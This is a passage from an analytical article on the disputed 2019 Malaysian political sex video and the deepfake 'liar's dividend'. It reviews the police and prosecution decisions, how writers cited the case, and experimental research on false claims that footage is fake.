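A later case in the Philippines shows why privately obtained reports call for caution. A vlogger known as Maharlika promoted a video said to show President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and read out a report from an unknown source, which said five tests had found no tampering. She could not explain how she had identified the man as Marcos. Experts consulted by the fact-checking organisation VERA Files then found traces of facial manipulation.

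### A paid plot

In his statement of 18 July, Hamid also accused the leader of a political party of masterminding a "wicked pact" to embarrass and tarnish a certain individual. He named neither person. Malaysiakini's *Police* (2019) reports him as saying that people had received hundreds of thousands of ringgit to produce the video, and gives his Malay word for "produced", "dihasilkan". At the time, 100,000 ringgit was worth about US$24,000.

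News outlets disagreed about what the money was for. The Star's *IGP* (2019) reported that it was for producing the video, The Malaysian Insight that it was for circulating it, and Chew that it was for both. The Malay wording fits production better, but the word can mean filming a video as well as forging one.

A paid plot would explain the anonymous WhatsApp groups and the apparently forged bank documents, but it would not prove that the video was fabricated. The money could have paid for a secret recording of real events, a staged scene with a lookalike, or a forgery. Hamid said in the same statement that there was a plot and that the footage was probably authentic. If the examiners were right that nobody had altered the video, forgery is less likely, but a staged scene would pass the same tests as a secret recording.

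The public never saw the evidence for the plot. Anwar repeatedly denied involvement. The Malaysian Insight reported that by early September the police had detained eleven people, including Haziq and Anwar's political secretary, and released them all on bail. No charges followed, so no court tested Hamid's claim.

### The decision not to prosecute

Thomas's deputies had reviewed the evidence and unanimously recommended against charging anyone, because the examiners could not identify the men. Thomas accepted their advice. He attributed the long wait mainly to the forensic reports, and partly to the need for extra government funding for the investigation.

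That reasoning fits charges over the acts shown better than charges over distribution, because prosecutors would not normally need to know who appears in obscene material to convict someone of circulating it. The police had also been investigating distribution, but the statement quoted in the press mentioned only Section 377B and Section 377D, which covers outrages on decency. It gave no separate reason for not charging anyone suspected of spreading the clips.

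Lokman threatened to sue Thomas for failing in his duty, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Umno’s Lokman threatens legal action against AG over stand on sex video* (2020). Opposition politicians alleged political interference, which Hamid denied.

Thomas said prosecutors could reopen the investigation if new evidence appeared, and Hamid told reporters on 13 January, "The case is not closed", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Sex video case not closed, more evidence welcome, says IGP* (2020). When Wan Saiful claimed to have new information in September 2025, Asheeq Ali Sethi Alivi, a local PKR leader, urged the police to reopen the case and question Wan Saiful about his source, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cops must act on Wan Saiful’s claim on ‘Azmin video’* (2025).

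The lawyer Haniff Khatri Abdulla objected that Thomas had not addressed Haziq's confession. Haziq had identified himself, so the failure of facial recognition did not explain why prosecutors had taken no action against him. Haniff argued that Haziq should at least be charged with carnal intercourse, or possibly with criminal defamation if his accusation was false. He also wanted the distributors charged, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AG’s statement on sex video leads to more questions, says lawyer*.

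Former prime minister Najib Razak said prosecutors should charge Haziq with making a false police report. The criminal lawyer N. Sivananthan replied that a decision based on lack of evidence did not mean the report was false, and that convicting someone requires much stronger evidence than persuading the public. This may also explain the silence about the confession, since the examiners had not been able to identify Haziq in the footage either, and a case against him would have depended heavily on his own words. Thomas did not say whether that was his reason.

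## Was this a genuine recording dismissed as a fake?

Nobody can answer this question without knowing who is in the clips. Even so, writers on deepfakes often cite the case as an early example of the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake once the public knows that convincing fakes exist.

The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2018), a paper they posted online eleven months before the clips reached WhatsApp. Most of the harms they listed come from fakes that people believe, but the liar's dividend can arise when someone accused on the basis of a genuine recording calls it a deepfake. They wrote that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public", because the excuse becomes more plausible as people learn more about the technology. They also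 expected the excuse to appeal to people who already wanted to believe it.

A case fits this account only if the recording is genuine, the audience knows that such fakes are possible, and the person who calls it fake gains from doing so.

### Testing the case

Chesney and Citron were describing a recording that shows the accused person's "real words and actions". An unaltered video of somebody else would be authentic, but it would not be evidence for the accusation. The examiners thought the Malaysian footage was probably authentic but could not identify the men in it, so their findings give some support to the claim that the video is unaltered, but not to the claim that it shows Azmin.

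Whether the denials were false depends on the same missing fact. There are three main possibilities:

| What the clips show | "The video is fake" | "That is not me" | Liar's dividend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forgery | True | True | No |
| Unaltered footage of another man | False | True | No, because the accused has nothing to escape |
| Unaltered footage of the accused | False | False | Yes, if the claim helped him |

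The forensic findings make a forgery less likely but don't help anyone choose between the other two possibilities.

A false claim of fabrication may be sincere. Someone convinced that the man was not Azmin could reasonably have concluded that the video was forged. If it was unaltered footage of a lookalike, that person would have been wrong to call it forged but right that the accusation against Azmin was false. People also use "fake" loosely, and some would apply it to a staged scene that an examiner would call authentic because the footage was unaltered.

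The audience probably knew that fakes were possible. Within days of the leak a columnist was calling "deepfake" a buzzword, and Mahathir's remark about clever people and pictures relied on his listeners finding forgery plausible. But it is unclear how many Malaysians had heard of deepfakes before June 2019, and some presumably learned the word from coverage of the clips. Malaysians also had an older reason for suspicion in the two prosecutions of Anwar, so some of the doubt about the clips would have existed without deepfakes.

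That also makes the benefit of calling the video a fake hard to measure. Azmin kept his job, but Mahathir's protection and the failure to identify the men explain this at least as well as the claim of fabrication does. The dividend is whatever extra credibility a denial gains because the public knows about deepfakes, so measuring it would mean comparing the claim of fabrication with a plain denial that doesn't mention forgery.

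The case therefore fits the definition only in part. It shows that people can call a video fake during a serious political crisis even when examiners find no sign of fakery. It can't show that a liar benefited, because nobody has established that anyone lied.

### How it became a standard example

Deeptrace did much to bring the case to an international audience. In its September 2019 report, the company said it had given technical advice on the cases in Malaysia and Gabon, and presented them together as evidence that deepfakes were already disrupting politics.

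The report made two different claims about the two cases. In the foreword, chief executive Giorgio Patrini wrote that they "saw deepfakes linked to" an alleged cover-up and a smear campaign, which could easily lead a reader to think that somebody had made a deepfake. The conclusion made a claim that fits the evidence much better, that "awareness of deepfakes alone" was destabilizing political processes. This would be true even if both videos were genuine.

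Deeptrace reported that international experts had found no signs of manipulation in the Malaysian video. It left out Patrini's own statement in June that the resolution was too low for a conclusive analysis. It also left out the police announcement on 18 July that they could not link Azmin to the footage, although Deeptrace collected cases until the end of August. Deeptrace sold detection technology and had a commercial reason to stress the threat. However, it did acknowledge that examiners had found no manipulation in either video, which a company only seeking customers might have omitted.

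The Gabon case is a weaker parallel to the Malaysian one than their pairing suggests. President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months when his government released a video of him giving a New Year's address on 31 December 2018. He looked stiff and odd, and opponents, including the politician Bruno Ben Moubamba, declared it a deepfake meant to hide his illness or death. A week later, soldiers staged a failed coup, citing his appearance in the video as proof that something was wrong. Forensic analysis did not show that the video was a deepfake, and MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes his appearance mainly to poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery.

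In Gabon, opponents doubted a video that the government had released to reassure people, while in Malaysia the doubt came from the accused man's side. Bongo's opponents were not trying to escape blame for anything they had done, so the Gabon case does not fit Chesney and Citron's definition either. It was also easier to resolve because Bongo could appear in public, and later did. No public appearance could show whether Azmin was in a hotel room in Sandakan.

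Later writers lost some of these distinctions. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), a study of American voters, mentions a disputed Malaysian sex video but names the wrong politician, Haziq's employer Shamsul Iskandar. In a commentary the same year, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes, this election*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno wrote that "we have seen deepfakes used to" accuse politicians of sexual scandals and even to launch a military coup. For the scandals, they linked to Ker's article about Haziq's confession, which Ker had thought looked authentic, and for the coup, to an article about Gabon. They added that the authenticity of such material was often disputed, but they still used two videos that nobody had shown to be deepfakes as examples of deepfakes.

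### Does claiming a fake work?

The best evidence on whether the tactic works comes from experiments that use scandals known to be real. Between February 2021 and November 2022, Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive. In most of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented one that dismissed the story as false or the video as a deepfake.

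They tested two versions of the statement because they thought the tactic could work in two ways. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true amid so much misinformation. This was meant to make people less sure that the scandal had happened, which they call informational uncertainty. The other version blamed the politician's opponents and gave supporters a reason to unite, which they call oppositional rallying. Mahathir's remark resembles the first version, and Azmin's talk of a "nefarious plot" resembles the second.

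When participants had read about the scandal, appeals to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and rallying raised it by 0.21. If answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves the average person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a claim of misinformation.

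The results for video were much weaker. Appeals to uncertainty had no significant effect in either of the two video experiments. Rallying had no significant effect in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. By then, the share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, and an election had just taken place, so party feeling was high. The experiments could not establish which of these mattered, or whether the two samples simply differed. The comparison between text and video is also imperfect, because the politician denied the story in the text experiments but alleged a deepfake in the video ones. The deepfake claim may be harder to believe, since it implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one.

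It isn't obvious which result applies better to Malaysia. The scandal was about a video, but many people would have known the clips only from news reports, so they were more like the participants who read a text. Those who watched the clips saw much less clear footage than the experimental videos, in which the speaker was easy to identify. A blurred clip may leave more room for doubt, but Schiff and colleagues did not test one.

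Their experiments are also relevant to Erin Cook's comparison of the affair to a Rorschach test. Rallying statements raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the opposing party. If Malaysians reacted similarly, the claim of fabrication could have increased support for Azmin even among people who weren't already his supporters. But American party loyalties are a poor match for a quarrel inside PKR, so the results only give a reason to doubt that the claim affected his supporters alone.

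One experiment, with 2,996 people, came closest to isolating the liar's dividend. It compared three responses to a written report: an appeal to uncertainty that claimed misinformation, a plain denial, and an apology. Claiming misinformation beat apologizing by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. Azmin's own statement did not call the video fake, and this result suggests that his allies' talk of forgery may have added little to his denial. However, deepfakes may also have made plain denials more believable, which the experiment could not test.

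In another of the experiments, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed the small gain the claim had produced. The Malaysian police announcement of 18 July was roughly a fact-check of the claim that the video was fabricated. But it came five weeks after the leak and did not refute Azmin's denial that he was in the video, so there is little reason to think it had the same effect.

### Later evidence from Germany and Sudan

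In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel doubted that video was as resistant to false claims of fakery as the American results implied. About half the videos in the earlier work were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe things they have seen before. So in early 2024 the researchers showed a mostly young German sample genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a statement calling the video a deepfake or an apology. The analysis covered 182 people, nearly two thirds of them students.

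Both politicians were rated much higher on leadership ability after claiming the video was a deepfake than after apologizing. On a seven-point scale, one averaged 4.39 after the claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other averaged 4.07 and 3.01. People who read the claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated, though their average answers were near "undecided".

The false claim's advantage over the apology was 1.22 points in leadership ratings, and the researchers' analysis attributed only 0.20 of it, about a sixth, to people thinking the video was manipulated. The rest may have come from the apology, which included an admission of being drunk at work. Because nobody saw the video without a response, the experiment can't separate the benefit of the false claim from the harm done by the apology.

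In Malaysia, an apology would have meant confessing to a serious crime, so an accused minister would hardly have considered one, whether or not he was in the video. His realistic alternatives to claiming fabrication were a plain denial or silence, so the German experiment's comparison with an apology doesn't fit this case. The experiment does suggest that people can be persuaded to distrust a genuine video, at least when they don't know the politician and have no stake in the outcome, but Malaysians in 2019 knew Azmin well and had a great deal at stake.

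A Sudanese politician's claim that a leaked recording was AI-generated seems to have failed badly. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied replies to two posts on X during Sudan's civil war. In the first, from July 2023, Mubarak Ardol said a leaked recording of a conversation involving him was AI-generated, but investigators concluded that it was authentic. Of 105 popular replies to his statement, 91.4% expressed distrust and only 1.9% believed him. The second post, from March 2024, presented an AI-generated recording of the army chief, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, as genuine. Of 106 replies, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% expressed trust.

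People mostly rejected both posts, but often for reasons unrelated to how the recordings sounded. In the distrustful replies to the fake, only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified concerned AI. Many more concerned the motives and reputation of the person who had posted it. Some people believed the fake recording and defended what the general appeared to say. Ardol's critics more often discussed the technology, arguing that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices and inside jokes, but many just distrusted him or told him to stand by his words.

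These figures describe popular comments, which are a poor guide to public opinion because the people who reply to a politician on X are not typical citizens and the most-liked replies tend to be the most hostile. Still, Ardol's experience shows that whether people accept the excuse depends heavily on who offers it. Azmin had a prime minister willing to call the video fake on his behalf.

Mohamed also describes a case similar to Gabon's. Supporters of the Sudanese army spread a rumour that Hemedti, the commander of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that videos of him were AI-generated. In a survey by the fact-checkers Beam Reports, 378 people had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour, and only 52.6% of them believed it was real. The case shows how readily people dismiss a video that contradicts what they hope is true, though it is not an example of the liar's dividend, because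 the disbelief helped Hemedti's enemies.

### From suspected fakes to real ones

In March 2020, two days after Muhyiddin became prime minister, the human rights organization WITNESS held a workshop on deepfakes in Petaling Jaya, near Kuala Lumpur. The 35 participants, including journalists, fact-checkers and activists, came from Malaysia and eight other Asian countries. Each placed twelve stickers on a wall of possible threats. According to WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2020), a "zero trust" world, in which people stop believing recordings altogether, received the most stickers. Participants also worried that under-resourced courts would reject video evidence, and the fact-checkers specifically mentioned the liar's dividend.

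At the time, the organizers noted that deepfakes had rarely appeared in elections or politics. By September 2025, Malaysian politicians were being explicitly threatened with deepfakes. On 12 September, an anonymous sender emailed Wong Chen, the member of parliament for Subang, threatening to release a fake sex video with his face in it unless he paid US$100,000 in cryptocurrency within three days. Three other politicians, including a senator and a state assemblyman, also went to the police, according to The Star's *Bukit Aman confirms report from four politicians over AI lewd video blackmail* (2025). The number of known targets soon reached ten. The head of the police suggested that the motive was money, according to Focus Malaysia's *PDRM probes AI-generated porn threats against 10 politicians*.

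The blackmailers sent nearly identical emails with the same set of screenshots, changing little but the face, and Wong called the attempt "lazy and unprofessional", according to MustShareNews. Anybody who compared the pictures could see that they were fakes, which made the politicians' denials easy to believe. But if a forger made only one video for one target, there would be no copies to compare.

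In May 2026, Samantha Khoo connected the blackmail with the 2019 case in *Political Deepfakes and the Fragility of Authority in Malaysia*. She argues that once the public finds digital manipulation plausible, disputes over authenticity become "political resources" that politicians use to defend themselves, attack rivals or spread uncertainty. She correctly points out that forensic analysis did little to settle the argument about Azmin, but the analysts were mostly answering a different question from the one his career depended on.

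Her broader point applies more strongly to the years since 2019. When a video really is fake, the denial is true, and the more true denials listeners have heard, the more reason they have to believe the next one. Suppose that two of every ten politicians who call a sex video fake are telling the truth. A listener with no other evidence should doubt them. If easily made forgeries raise that number to eight in ten, the same listener should usually believe them, including the two who are lying. Someone with a genuine recording of one of those two would then find it harder to convince anyone.
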